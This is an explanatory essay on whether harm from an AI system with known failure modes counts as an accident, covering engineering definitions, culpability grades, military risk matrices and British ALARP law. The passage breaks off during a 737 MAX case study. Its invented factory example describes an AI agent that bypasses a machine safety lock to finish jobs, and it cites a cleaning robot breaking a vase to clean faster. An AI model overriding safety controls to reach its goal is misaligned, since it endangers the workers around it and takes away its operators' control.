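# Foreseen and accepted risks, and the line between accident and recklessness

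## The question and the distinctions it needs

In safety engineering, an accident is an event that is "undesired and unplanned (but not necessarily unexpected)" and that causes at least a specified level of loss. The definition comes from *Safeware*, a 1995 textbook by Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT. Ladkin (1998) treats her definitions as definitive because they rest on about seven years of research into the engineering literature. Analysts stipulate what counts as a loss, such as a death, an injury, a sum of money or a poisoned river, and how large it has to be.

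The words in brackets create a puzzle. Suppose a company builds an AI system, sees it misbehave in testing, documents the misbehaviour and releases the system anyway. Months later the system misbehaves in the same way and injures someone. Nobody at the company wanted or planned this, so under Leveson's definition the injury is an accident, regardless of the company's own test report. Many people would find that hard to accept, because calling something an accident usually excuses it, and saying "we knew it might do that" sounds more like admitting fault.

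Does harm of this sort still count as an accident when the developer had access to published warnings and information about known failures? The answer depends on the state of mind of the people and companies who build, test and deploy the system, not on whether the AI system itself knew or wanted anything. Some of the disagreement is about what "accident" means, and some is about blame.

### Four things people mean by "accident"

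When people call an event an accident, they often mean only that nobody intended it. Merriam-Webster defines one sense of *accident* as "lack of intention or necessity" and illustrates it with two people who met by accident rather than by design. In this sense, a driver who hits a cyclist while reaching for a phone has had an accident, however careless the driver was.

"Not planned" is close in meaning to "not intended", but an act can be intended without being planned, like a punch thrown in sudden anger. An event can also be part of one person's plan and not another's. *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, a set of lecture slides by Leveson, counts intentional losses as accidents along with inadvertent ones. On this usage, a saboteur's fire is an accident because the people who run the plant did not plan it. The US Department of Defense's safety standard, quoted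 in SEBoK's *System Safety*, similarly treats a mishap as an "unplanned event or series of events" that kills, injures or does damage. And an event can be unplanned even though people planned for it, as when a fire breaks out in a hotel that has bought fire extinguishers.

Definitions also differ on whether an accident must be unexpected. SafetyLit, a database of research on injuries, describes an accident as "an unintentional, unplanned, unanticipated event" that injures or kills. Merriam-Webster's first sense likewise combines "unforeseen" and "unplanned". Leveson keeps "unplanned" but deliberately drops "unforeseen". In a later glossary, *Definitions and Terminology*, Ladkin drops both and defines an accident as any event whose consequences include harm, usually significant harm. Ordinary speech is not consistent either. Merriam-Webster's *Simple Definition of accident* explains "an accident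 waiting to happen" as a person or thing that is dangerous or unsafe, and people who use the phrase already foresee the accident.

Finally, people use "accident" to mean that nobody is at fault. The same simple dictionary gives the example of a man who says that no one is to blame for his illness, which was "just an accident of nature". But the fuller dictionary also has a nearly opposite sense, in which accidents result "especially from carelessness or ignorance". Its legal sense excludes only fault by the injured person, so somebody else may still be to blame.

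Girasek's *Does Scientific Evidence Support a Ban on Using the Word "Accident"?* reviewed eleven studies from seven countries, published between 1979 and 2012. Between 56% and 89% of respondents thought that events the researchers had called accidents were preventable. So calling an event an accident does not seem to persuade most people that it was unavoidable. But an event can be preventable without being foreseen or blameworthy, so these figures do not show whether respondents also thought the events were surprising or blameless.

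Two people can therefore agree on every fact about the injury and still disagree over whether to call it an accident. Nobody intended or planned it, but the company expected that something like it might happen. A dictionary definition of "accident" can't settle whether the company was at fault.

### The state of mind of whoever took the risk

Fault comes in degrees, and criminal lawyers have ranked them. The *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that the American Law Institute drafted for US states to adopt, has four grades of culpability, and below them lies the case of no fault at all. For someone whose conduct injures another person, they run as follows:

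- Purpose: the person is trying to bring the injury about.
- Knowledge: the person is practically certain that the injury will follow, without aiming at it.
- Recklessness: the person is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk of injury and takes it anyway.
- Negligence: the person is unaware of such a risk but ought to have noticed it.
- No fault: the risk was justified, or no reasonable person would have noticed it.

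A "person" under the Code can be a corporation as well as a human being. The Code also treats "intentionally" as a synonym for "purposely", so an injury that someone was practically certain of causing, but did not aim to cause, counts as unintended. "Not intended" therefore rules out only purpose. "Not expected" also rules out knowledge and recklessness, since both require that the person foresaw the harm at least as a possibility. "Nobody's fault" rules out negligence too, which leaves only the last item on the list. Someone who moves from "we didn't intend it" to "we weren't at fault" has not ruled out knowledge, recklessness or negligence.

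Recklessness requires awareness of the risk, which distinguishes it from negligence. The risk must also be unjustified, so a person who knowingly takes a risk worth taking is innocent of recklessness. A surgeon who operates on a dying patient knows that the operation may kill, but nobody calls the surgeon reckless for that reason alone.

### Hazard, risk and what is left over

In engineering, a hazard is a state of a system that can lead to a loss, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) describes a hazardous state as one "for which there are conditions under which a loss can occur". Her 1995 definition was stricter, requiring that the state, together with other conditions in the system's surroundings, would lead "inevitably" to an accident.

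Ladkin used a toy world to show what was wrong with "inevitably" in Leveson's 1995 definition of a hazard. The world contains three objects, two that make up the system and a third that is its surroundings. Each can step from position 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, and only one moves at a time. The loss happens when the three stand at 1, 2 and 3 respectively. When they stand at 1, 1 and 3, the next move is equally likely to be the first object's, which rules out the loss for good, or the second's, which causes it at once. The system can therefore have an accident directly from a state in which even the worst surroundings made the accident only 50% likely, so by the 1995 definition no hazard preceded it. Leveson's later wording, which uses "can", covers this case. The difference matters for AI systems that fail probabilistically, since such a system may be dangerous even if no state of the world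 makes it certain to fail.

*Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft safety standards, defines risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. In his glossary, Ladkin prefers a definition that goes back to the mathematician Abraham de Moivre in 1711, in which risk is the expected value of harm. In the simplest case, this is the expected number of harms multiplied by the badness of each. Ladkin adds that the harms need not all be measured on one scale. Deaths, dollars and ruined ecosystems can be counted separately, so a person who objects to pricing an injury can still speak of risk.

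Leveson has moved away from this approach. In the accident model she now uses, risk depends on how well a system's controls can enforce its safety constraints and is not defined by estimated probabilities of failure. But anyone weighing a harm against a benefit still needs some idea of how much harm to expect, and the older sense of risk is the useful one for that purpose.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures are taken. ISO/IEC hold that some always remains, because all products and systems include hazards. They therefore define safety as freedom from risk that is not *tolerable*. A tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. Leveson's *Safety-III* instead defines safety as freedom from the losses that a system's stakeholders consider unacceptable. Under either definition, a manufacturer can knowingly sell a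 product with some remaining danger and still be acting as manufacturers ordinarily do. Knowing about some residual risk cannot be enough to make a company a wrongdoer, since every ladder maker knows that its ladders carry some.

Two more terms are specific to AI. A misaligned system pursues something other than what its developers or users want. A known failure mode is a way of going wrong that people have already seen in tests or in use, or have described in published work. A system can be misaligned or show a known failure mode without any part having broken. Leveson makes a similar point about conventional software, which she argues mostly causes losses by doing exactly what its developers intended in a setting where that behaviour is unsafe. The developers of a misaligned system did not want the behaviour, but the computer is still working properly.

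### An invented example: the factory agent

This example and its figures are invented. A company lets an AI agent, a program that chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal, run the equipment in its factories. A safety lock keeps each machine still while a worker is within reach. In tests, the agent bypasses the lock in 2 of every 10,000 tasks to finish a job that the lock is holding up. The company wants the job done with the lock on, so the agent is to that extent misaligned. The bypass is a known failure mode, and the hazard is a machine that can move with its lock off.

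The company fits a safeguard that stops 90% of the bypasses, so they still get through in 2 of every 100,000 tasks. The agent performs 10 million tasks a year. Assume that each remaining bypass injures one worker, and value each injury at $50,000. The company could also fit a second safeguard, which would halve the remaining injuries.

| | Injuries per task | Expected injuries a year | Expected harm a year |
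|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 2 in 10,000 | 2,000 | $100 million |
| First safeguard only | 2 in 100,000 | 200 | $10 million |
| Both safeguards | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | $5 million |

The residual risk with the first safeguard is thus 200 injuries a year, or $10 million. The second safeguard would prevent $5 million of harm a year. The example leaves open only the cost of fitting it.

The example gives the company more certainty than it would have in practice, because it assumes that far more than 10,000 tests have established the bypass rate. A developer who had seen two bypasses in only 10,000 tests would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 7 bypasses per 10,000 tasks. With the first safeguard in place, that range corresponds to between 24 and about 720 injuries a year.

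### Foreseeing a kind of event and foreseeing a particular one

The company's safety engineer cannot predict any single injury. If asked before each task whether it will injure anyone, the engineer can sensibly answer no every time and will be right in 49,999 cases out of 50,000. The engineer also cannot tell which worker will be injured next, at which machine or on what day.

Now ask whether anyone at all will get hurt this year. If the tasks are independent of one another, the chance that none of them injures anybody is 

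(1 − 0.00002)^10,000,000 ≈ e^−200,

which is about 10^−87. (When a great many independent tasks each carry a tiny chance of harm, the chance of no harm at all is close to *e* raised to minus the expected number of harms.) For practical purposes an injury-free year is impossible. The engineer can even say roughly how many injuries to expect, since in 95 years out of 100 the total would fall between about 172 and 228. Independence is a generous assumption for many copies of one program, which may all go wrong in the same circumstances. Failures that cluster would spread the yearly totals more widely and make a year without injuries less improbable, though the average would stay at 200.

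There is no obvious point between a single task and the whole year at which ignorance turns into foresight. If the tasks are spread evenly over the year, the chance of no injury is 58% for any given day, about 2% for a week, and about 1 in 17 million for a month. The engineer has the same information in each case, and only the description of the event becomes broader.

The company was almost certain that some worker would be injured after a bypass, but it did not foresee any particular injury. If an accident is an event that was "not expected", each injury might count as an accident, while the yearly total could not. The grade of fault also depends on how the harm is described. If the harm is that some worker or other gets hurt, the company was practically certain of it, which sounds like knowledge. If the harm is the injury to this worker on this task, the company saw a 1 in 50,000 chance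 of it, and a critic could allege recklessness at most.

The arithmetic alone is not enough to conclude that the company injures people knowingly. A large ambulance service is practically certain, over enough journeys, to hurt somebody in a crash, but few would say that its managers knowingly injure people. The factory company, however, has traced its 200 injuries through tests to a single fault in one product, and it knows of a safeguard that would prevent half of them.

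## The view that any unplanned loss is an accident, foreseen or not

Under the usual engineering definitions, each of the factory's 200 injuries is an accident, even though the company's own engineer predicted the total. Engineers have a good reason for defining accidents this way, although it may look like a loophole.

### What the definitions require

One US Department of Energy definition of an accident is "an unplanned sequence of events that results in undesirable consequences". A second covers only unplanned events that point to a failure of the department's own safety controls and are serious enough to cross a set threshold. Neither definition mentions whether anyone expected the events. A third, for a particular kind of safety review, covers events that merely have the potential for undesirable consequences. Reviewers can therefore discuss an accident that has never happened, which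 they could hardly do if an accident had to be something nobody had thought of.

*MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's 2012 standard for system safety, defines a "mishap" as an event that results in "unintentional death, injury, occupational illness", or in damage to equipment, property or the environment. Only the harm has to be unintentional, so a scheduled test firing that injures a bystander is a mishap even if the firing itself went ahead as planned. The word "unplanned" appears only in the neighbouring definition of a hazard, as a condition that could lead to an unplanned event. In a set of slides on the standard's definitions, also titled *MIL-STD-882E*, Rodriguez (2012) explains that "unplanned" emphasises that mishaps are "typically" not planned.

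In aviation, even a deliberate crash can count as an accident. The UN's International Civil Aviation Organization sets out its rules for investigating crashes in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention. The annex defines an accident mainly by what happens to the people and the aircraft between boarding and leaving: somebody dies or is seriously injured, the aircraft is seriously damaged, or it goes missing. The definition leaves out some injuries, such as self-inflicted ones, but it has no general requirement that the event be unplanned, unintended or unexpected. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot flew an airliner into a French mountainside on purpose. The French investigators published their findings as an accident report, which described his action as deliberate and planned.

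Some official definitions require an accident to be unexpected. Canada's 2012 emergency management vocabulary defines an accident as an "unintended, unplanned and unexpected event" that disrupts an activity, whether or not it causes injury or damage. This definition is reproduced in an online glossary at Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. A Finnish definition in the same glossary also includes "unexpected". An Argentine one is stricter because it requires the event to be unforeseeable, which would exclude an event that nobody foresaw but somebody could have. The definitions from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the EU's railway safety directive don't require an accident to be unexpected or unforeseeable.

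| Definition | Condition on plan or intention | Must the event be unexpected? |
|---|---|---|
| *Safeware* textbook, 1995 | Undesired and unplanned | No, explicitly |
| US energy department | Unplanned, in two of three senses | No |
| US military ("mishap") | The harm is unintentional | No |
| ICAO, aviation | No general condition | No |
| IAEA, nuclear | Unintended | No |
| EU, railways | Unwanted or unintended, and sudden | No |
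| Canada, emergency management | Unintended and unplanned | Yes |
| Finland, public security | Unintentional and sudden | Yes |
| Argentina, emergency committees | Not premeditated | Yes, and unforeseeable |

The three definitions that require an accident to be unexpected come from vocabularies for emergencies and public security. The other six come from people who design, license or investigate machinery. Nine definitions are too few to prove a pattern, but the split makes sense because a fire brigade first hears of an accident when it is called out, while a designer may have considered the possibility of that accident years earlier.

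### Why engineers leave expectation out

Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, defines hazard analysis as the process of identifying hazards and their possible causes. Anyone who lists a hazard is already predicting a kind of accident. Ladkin gives the example of an aircraft flying below 28,000 feet over the Himalayas, which is a hazardous state because in some places the aircraft would hit a mountain.

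If an accident had to be unexpected, an aircraft hitting a mountain in the Himalayas would no longer be an accident once an analyst had written down the danger. Flying low there would also stop being a hazard, because a hazard is a state that can lead to an accident. A thorough enough analysis would leave no accidents to prevent, without making any aircraft safer.

The military procedure shows how much engineers rely on foreseeing mishaps. The Department of Defense requires its programmes to log every hazard they identify, along with the associated mishaps, the estimated risks, the chosen safeguards and any formal acceptance of the risk. A mishap therefore has an entry in the log before it happens. The standard also sorts mishaps by probability. In the scale as Rodriguez reproduces it, the highest level, "Frequent", covers mishaps that a whole fleet has "continuously experienced". That category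 would be empty if mishaps had to be surprising. The factory's injuries, at more than one every two days, would plausibly belong in it.

Leveson says most industries would consider it foolish, and even malpractice, not to act against "known or easily knowable" potential for losses. She also wants engineers to look for such losses. She criticises safety efforts that assume a design is safe and then gather evidence to support that assumption. System safety engineers instead try to show that the design is unsafe, and so they find dangers that its designers missed.

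If only unexpected losses counted as accidents, a company that wanted its losses to be called accidents would have a reason not to look for hazards. The engineering definition removes that incentive, but it also lets a company that found a fault and did nothing call its losses accidents, just as a company that repaired most of the fault can. Engineers can accept this because they do not use the word to excuse anyone.

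### Accidents as failures of control

Engineers have traditionally explained an accident as a chain of events that begins when a part breaks or a person makes a mistake. Leveson's model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats an accident as a failure to enforce safety constraints, which are conditions that the system's behaviour has to meet, such as "no machine moves while a worker is within reach".

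Controllers enforce these constraints. A controller can be a computer program, an operator, a manager, a company or a government agency. Controllers form a hierarchy, in which each one gives commands or sets rules for the level below, gets feedback from it, and acts on a picture of what is happening there, which Leveson calls a process model. An analyst starts with the physical process and works upwards, asking at each level which constraint the controller failed to enforce, what information it had, and why the decision seemed reasonable at the time.

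Leveson applies the model to the loss of a US military satellite in April 1999. The satellite cost about $800 million and its launcher another $433 million. Somebody preparing the flight software had typed −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476 in a filter that processed measurements of the rocket's roll. With the wrong value, the filter reported almost no roll. The flight control program steered accordingly, which made the upper stage tumble until it had used up the propellant for its small steering engines. The upper stage left the satellite in a useless orbit. Both programs worked correctly on the instructions and data they had, so neither had failed.

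A chain-of-events analysis could stop at the typing error. Leveson goes on to ask why nobody caught it:

- The outside firm that was supposed to verify the software used default values in its tests, not the values that would fly.
- The main contractor had no documented process for creating the file that contained the number.
- The Air Force office that administered the contract did not monitor how the contractor developed its software.

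All of these breached safety constraints, just as the program's bad steering commands did. The Air Force office, for instance, had to make sure the contractor had an effective safety programme. An analyst therefore examines managers as part of the system, and an operator's mistake is never a complete explanation.

There was also a warning a week before the launch, when engineers at Cape Canaveral saw that the filter's readings were much lower than they expected. One of them left a voicemail and sent an email, and colleagues in Denver attributed the difference to a planned change in the filter's values. On launch day another engineer ran a check, but the checking software also used default values and showed no problem.

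Leveson also calls a second case an accident, though it comes closer to foreseen harm. In April 1994, American F-15 fighters over northern Iraq shot down US Army Black Hawk helicopters that their pilots had mistaken for Iraqi ones. Six months earlier, helicopter pilots had complained that fighters were locking their radar onto them too often and said they urgently needed to be able to talk to the fighters by radio, but they got new radios only after the shootdown.

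In both cases, however, people in charge had a false picture of the situation. The commander over Iraq believed that a radar aircraft was tracking the helicopters, and the engineers in Denver thought they had an innocent explanation for the readings. The factory managers have no such excuse, because they know the rate of injury and its cause. An analyst using STAMP could still say that they followed a bad rule for deciding when to release a product, or that no board or regulator had forbidden them to release one with a known bypass. The analysis would record what the managers knew, but not how much they were to blame.

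### Investigation without blame

Leveson deliberately leaves blame out. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), she writes that people investigate accidents either to find out whom to blame or to prevent the next one, and that the first aim gets in the way of the second. Any chain of events can be traced further back, so an investigator has to decide where to stop. One who is looking for a culprit will often stop after finding someone suitable to blame. When Leveson reviewed then-recent aerospace accidents involving software, she found that most of the reports had stopped after assigning blame, usually to the operators.

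She illustrates the problem with an American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilot wanted to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo and typed "R" into the flight computer. The approach chart used that letter for Rozo, but the computer used it for a different beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations of how the pilot's request led to the wrong entry. Two concern the crew, who did not check the entry or its effect on their course. The others concern the mismatch between chart and computer, the computer's design, the airline's training, the manufacturers' failure to warn airlines, and the lack of an international standard for navigation databases. Any of the seven would explain the crash well enough for a report, but if the investigators had blamed only the pilot, the next crew would have flown with the same chart and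 computer.

ICAO's Annex 13 makes this separation a rule. The sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, not to apportion blame or liability. This encourages witnesses to be frank, since people who expect punishment have reason to keep quiet. The rule does not make anyone immune, because courts and prosecutors can hold their own inquiries. Leveson does not think safety requires an absence of accountability either. She praises SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, and lists personal responsibility among the reasons for its success.

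A safety investigator who calls a loss an accident has not cleared anybody of blame. This is a good answer to the worry that the engineering definition excuses companies, as long as somebody else asks who was at fault. If a developer investigates its own system, publishes the result as an accident report and faces no other inquiry, readers may well take "accident" to mean that nobody was at fault.

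### What "unplanned" can mean

If foreseen losses can be accidents, the definition depends heavily on what "unplanned" means. It could mean that nobody intended the loss, that nobody prepared for it, or that nobody budgeted for it.

If "unplanned" means, first, that nobody had made provision for the loss, then no loss covered by an emergency plan could be an accident. In January 2005 the submarine USS *San Francisco* ran head-on into an underwater mountain, and one crew member died. According to Leveson, the submarine's emergency system for blowing water out of its main ballast tanks worked as intended, and it returned to port under its own power. The Navy had clearly provided for something like this, yet it would be bizarre to deny that the collision was an accident. The factory has already fitted a safeguard against the bypass. If it also keeps a first-aid team ready for the workers whom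 the safeguard fails to protect, none of its 200 injuries would be accidents on this reading.

The budget reading has more appeal, but it can classify injuries differently even when they happen in the same way. Suppose a company's accounts set aside $10 million for 200 injuries, and 228 workers get hurt in a bad year. It sounds odd to call the 200 budgeted injuries unplanned, but if they were planned, only the other 28 would be accidents. The company could also turn all 228 into accidents by not keeping a budget, so it would benefit from refusing to count the injuries it expects. Leveson observes that some industries seem to regard accidents as "the price of progress or of profits". She thinks these industries have been less successful at preventing them, but she still calls them accidents.

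Budgeting for something is also different from planning it. If, by luck, nobody at the factory got hurt all year, the company's plan would have gone better than expected, and the company would have $10 million left over. The injuries do nothing to make the plan work. A demolition firm's plan would have failed if the building were still standing at the end of the day, because the purpose of the plan was to destroy it.

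The remaining reading of "unplanned" is that nobody aimed at the loss, which fits the way engineers use the word. The US Air Force, as Joint Base Charleston quotes it, defines a mishap as "an unplanned or unsought event", which suggests that the two words are close in meaning. The shootdown over Iraq also fits, depending on how it is described. The F-15 pilots meant to destroy the helicopters in front of them, but nobody in the operation was trying to destroy American helicopters.

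All 200 of the factory's injuries are unplanned in this sense. They are also undesired, which is the other half of Leveson's definition, because the company would prefer that nobody got hurt. But if it leaves out the second safeguard to save money, it prefers 100 extra injuries to the cost of preventing them. An outcome can therefore be undesired in itself even when somebody chose the option that includes it.

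The Department of Defense's MIL-STD-882E complicates matters because its definition of "mishap" also includes "negative environmental impacts from planned events". If every shot at a firing range leaves some lead in the soil, the lead counts as a mishap even though the army plans the shooting and knows about the lead. If "unintentional" simply meant "not aimed at", the clause would seem unnecessary, since nobody fires a gun in order to pollute the ground. Perhaps the drafters worried that people would not call damage unintentional when it was certain to happen. A reader who shared that worry could also doubt that the factory's injuries are unintentional, since a year without any is practically impossible.

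Rodriguez gives a more practical reason for the clause. It lets environmental specialists use the standard's method of risk assessment. They could then apply the method to harms that few people would call accidents. The department has since widened the standard again. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, reports that a September 2023 amendment added a definition of civilian harm from military operations, so that weapon designers would take such harm into account. The amended standard's foreword mentions the risk of civilian harm separately from accidental death. In both cases the department wanted engineers to reduce a harm and did not first have to decide whether it was an accident.

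### "Unexpected" in AI safety

AI researchers adopted the word "accident" without settling whether it covered foreseen harm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2016), an early and influential list of research problems, defines accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from poorly designed AI systems. This is close to the engineering definition, but elsewhere the paper describes an accident, in very broad terms, as a case in which designers had a certain task in mind and the system they built for it produced results that were unexpected as well as harmful.

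The word "unexpected" fits badly with the rest of the paper, which was written to tell developers what to expect. One of its examples is a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way. If accidents have to be unexpected, the broken vase would be an accident for a developer who had never read the paper but not for one who had. A more charitable reading is that Amodei and his colleagues meant only that the designers did not intend the results. The difference between unexpected and unintended hardly mattered in 2016, when many of the failures they described were still hypothetical or confined to small experiments, but it matters a good deal once a developer has seen the failure in its own tests.

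Later writers mostly asked other questions about the term. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected to dividing all AI risks into accidents and misuse. They argued that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm and away from the pressures behind it, such as competition that tempts developers to neglect safety. Leveson makes much the same complaint about chains of events. Separately, people on online forums disputed whether foreseeable harm should be called an accident.

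Others replaced the word "accident". In 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, proposed a definition of "AI incident" that covers harm from the development, use or malfunction of an AI system, whether or not anyone intended or expected it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., 2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, from mistakes, in which the system does not know that its output will cause harm. This sorts these harms by what the system knows, so a harm would fall into the same category whether or not the developer had seen the fault in testing.

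## How safety engineering accepts a risk it knows about

The factory company expects 200 injuries a year. An engineer can call each one an accident, but somebody has to decide separately whether the company should run the machines at all. Safety engineers outside AI call this decision risk acceptance. Their procedure is to estimate the risk, reduce it, compare the remaining risk with some standard, and get a responsible official to sign off on it.

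Under the ISO/IEC guide's definition of safety, someone must judge a product's residual risk tolerable before calling it safe. The guide bases that judgment on society's current values but sets no numerical limit and does not specify who accepts the risk. The US military has detailed rules about who accepts a risk, while British law gives more guidance on how much risk is too much.

### Who signs: the US military's matrix

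Conference slides from NDIA, a US defence-industry association, list the eight steps of the military standard MIL-STD-882E. Engineers document their approach, identify the hazards, assess the risk of each, look for ways to reduce it, apply them, and check that they worked. An official accepts the remaining risk only after that check, and the programme then has to manage it for as long as the system exists.

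The standard also ranks the ways of reducing a risk. The best is to eliminate the hazard through design. Design changes that make a mishap less likely or less severe come second, followed by safety devices and then warnings. Signs, procedures, training and protective equipment come last, and they depend heavily on people acting correctly at the right moment.

To assess a risk, an analyst finds the hazard's place in a matrix of severity and probability:

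| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

A catastrophic mishap is one that could kill somebody, disable them totally and permanently, or cost at least $10 million. A marginal one could cost a worker at least a day's work, or cause a loss of between $100,000 and $1 million. (A sixth level of probability, "Eliminated", covers hazards that engineers have removed altogether.)

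The rating determines who has to sign. Slides from NDIA (2014) quote a Department of Defense instruction of November 2013. Before exposing people, equipment or the environment to a known hazard, the programme manager had to document that the right official had accepted the risk:

- Low or medium risk: the programme manager, who runs the project.
- Serious risk: someone at the level of a programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes.
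- High risk: the component acquisition executive, the most senior procurement official in a military service or agency.

Suppose a military depot ran the factory's agent on the same machines, with the first safeguard fitted. If the typical injury is a broken arm that keeps a worker at home for some weeks, its severity is "Marginal". Its probability is still "Frequent". Together these ratings make the risk "Serious", so the programme manager could not accept it alone.

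The matrix is too coarse to show how much the safeguards reduce injuries. The depot would have 2,000 injuries a year with no safeguard, 200 with one and 100 with both, but the rating is "Serious" in all three cases. A manager who cared only about the rating would have no reason to pay for either safeguard.

Fatal injuries would change the rating. If one injury in every 1,000 were fatal, the depot would expect a death every five years with the first safeguard, or four over a 20-year life. A mishap that will happen several times in the life of a fleet counts as "Occasional", and an occasional catastrophic mishap is a high risk, so the component acquisition executive would have to sign for it.

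The rating also depends on what counts as one mishap. A single injury costs $50,000 and is marginal, while a year's injuries cost $10 million, which would be catastrophic in a single event. Because the analyst rates each mishap separately, many small harms can stay at a lower level than one disaster with the same total cost.

An official's signature covers only what the official knew and approved. According to other slides from NDIA, a user representative has to concur before anyone accepts a serious or high risk, and the acceptance is valid for a given configuration of the system in a given environment and use. If the depot installed a new version of the agent, it could not simply rely on the old signature. AcqNotes' *Element 7 Accept Risk and Document* quotes the standard's rule that if mishap reports or user feedback show a known hazard to be more or less dangerous than people had thought,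 an official has to accept the revised risk. This makes it harder for a programme to get used to a danger that nobody has decided to accept.

The matrix does not specify when the official should refuse a risk. A programme can go ahead even with a high risk if someone senior enough signs for it.

### How much is enough: Edwards and ALARP

British law requires employers to reduce many risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Court of Appeal explained that standard in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. The law required the Board to make such roadways secure unless it could show that this was not reasonably practicable.

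Lord Justice Asquith said that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". A mine owner has to weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. The owner can leave the risk in place only if the two are grossly disproportionate, with the risk insignificant compared to the sacrifice. He also said that the owner must weigh them before the accident and must prove the disproportion. The Board lost because it had not proved this.

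Engineers call the resulting standard ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), makes ALARP part of a scheme with three regions of risk. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* traces these regions to earlier guidance on nuclear power stations. HSE regards risks in the top region as unacceptable whatever the benefits, except in unusual circumstances. Risks in the bottom region are broadly acceptable, and people treat them as trivial in daily life. Risks in between are tolerable if employers assess them properly, keep them as low as reasonably practicable and review them periodically.

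For a person's chance of being killed in a given year, HSE suggests these boundaries:

- 1 in 1,000 for workers. A higher risk is unacceptable for all but fairly exceptional groups.
- 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them in the wider interest of society.
- 1 in 1,000,000 for both groups. A lower risk is broadly acceptable, though employers still have to take any reasonably practicable precaution.

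HSE has a separate limit for disasters at a major industrial site. It would regard the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people as intolerable if the estimated frequency were above 1 in 5,000 a year.

These limits can rule out a risk no matter how senior the person willing to accept it. But HSE admits that the upper limits for individuals "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 about 1 in 13,000 workers died in farming, forestry and related work, and about 1 in 21,000 in construction, so even dangerous industries were well inside the limit. Whether a risk is acceptable therefore usually depends on the ALARP test.

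HSE also calls its figures guidelines to be interpreted with common sense, and they apply only to risks of death. In a document on nuclear risk, ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, explains that different industries don't need exactly the same limits, because people accept some hazards more easily than others. Practitioners may still treat the figures as more exact than this. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues make this complaint in the title of their paper, *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*.

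### Does the factory have to fit the second safeguard?

Suppose the factory is in Britain and the second safeguard would cost $8 million a year and prevent 100 injuries. The company would be paying $80,000 to prevent each injury but values preventing one at $50,000, so a test that weighs costs and benefits equally would reject the safeguard.

Under ALARP, the company can reject the safeguard only if the $8 million cost is *grossly* disproportionate to the $5 million benefit. The cost is 1.6 times the benefit, and neither Asquith nor HSE fixed a ratio at which disproportion becomes gross. In its evidence to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, HSE suggested a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, and from 2 to 10 for risks to the public. At a factor of 3, the company would have to spend up to $15 million a year to prevent these injuries. It would also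 struggle to argue that 100 injuries are insignificant compared to $8 million. So the company would probably have to fit the safeguard, even though the cost exceeds the benefit.

The numerical limits wouldn't help the company. Suppose 10,000 people work near the machines and, as before, one injury in 1,000 is fatal. Each worker then has a 1 in 50,000 chance of being killed this way in a given year. This is one-fiftieth of the upper limit for workers but 20 times the level that HSE considers broadly acceptable. The risk is in the middle region, where it is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable.

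ALARP can require a company to spend $8 million preventing 100 injuries when the same money would prevent 160 elsewhere, at $50,000 each. An economist might call this a waste, and the objection is strong when the same people pay for the safeguard and benefit from it. Here, though, the workers get hurt and the company keeps the savings. The company also does the calculation, and has a reason to overestimate the costs and underestimate the injuries. HSE describes gross disproportion as a way of deliberately skewing the balance towards the benefits of a precaution, which seems sensible when the company has this incentive.

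The calculation assumes that the company knows the bypass rate. If it had seen only two bypasses in 10,000 tests, the second safeguard might prevent anywhere from 12 to 360 injuries a year, worth between $0.6 million and $18 million. The safeguard would cost 13 times what it saves at the low end of that range and less than half of what it saves at the high end. Because the employer has to prove gross disproportion, a company that had done so little testing could not safely rely on the low figure.

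HSE might not do this arithmetic at all, because it expects employers to follow established good practice regardless of risk estimates. In one of its examples, if good practice requires a guard to keep people away from a machine's moving parts, the guard has to be in place however briefly the machine runs. A lock that the agent can bypass is like a guard that is occasionally missing, so an inspector could reasonably tell the company to fix the lock without calculating what an injury is worth.

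### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had wrongly indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high, and flight-control software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency directive on 7 November, FlightGlobal reports. It reminded pilots how to deal with this kind of failure. On 3 December the FAA completed a risk assessment of the MAX. Democratic staff of a congressional committee later investigated both Boeing and the FAA, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) sets out the main assumptions:

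- 4,800 aircraft would eventually be in service, with a fleet lifetime of about 30 years.
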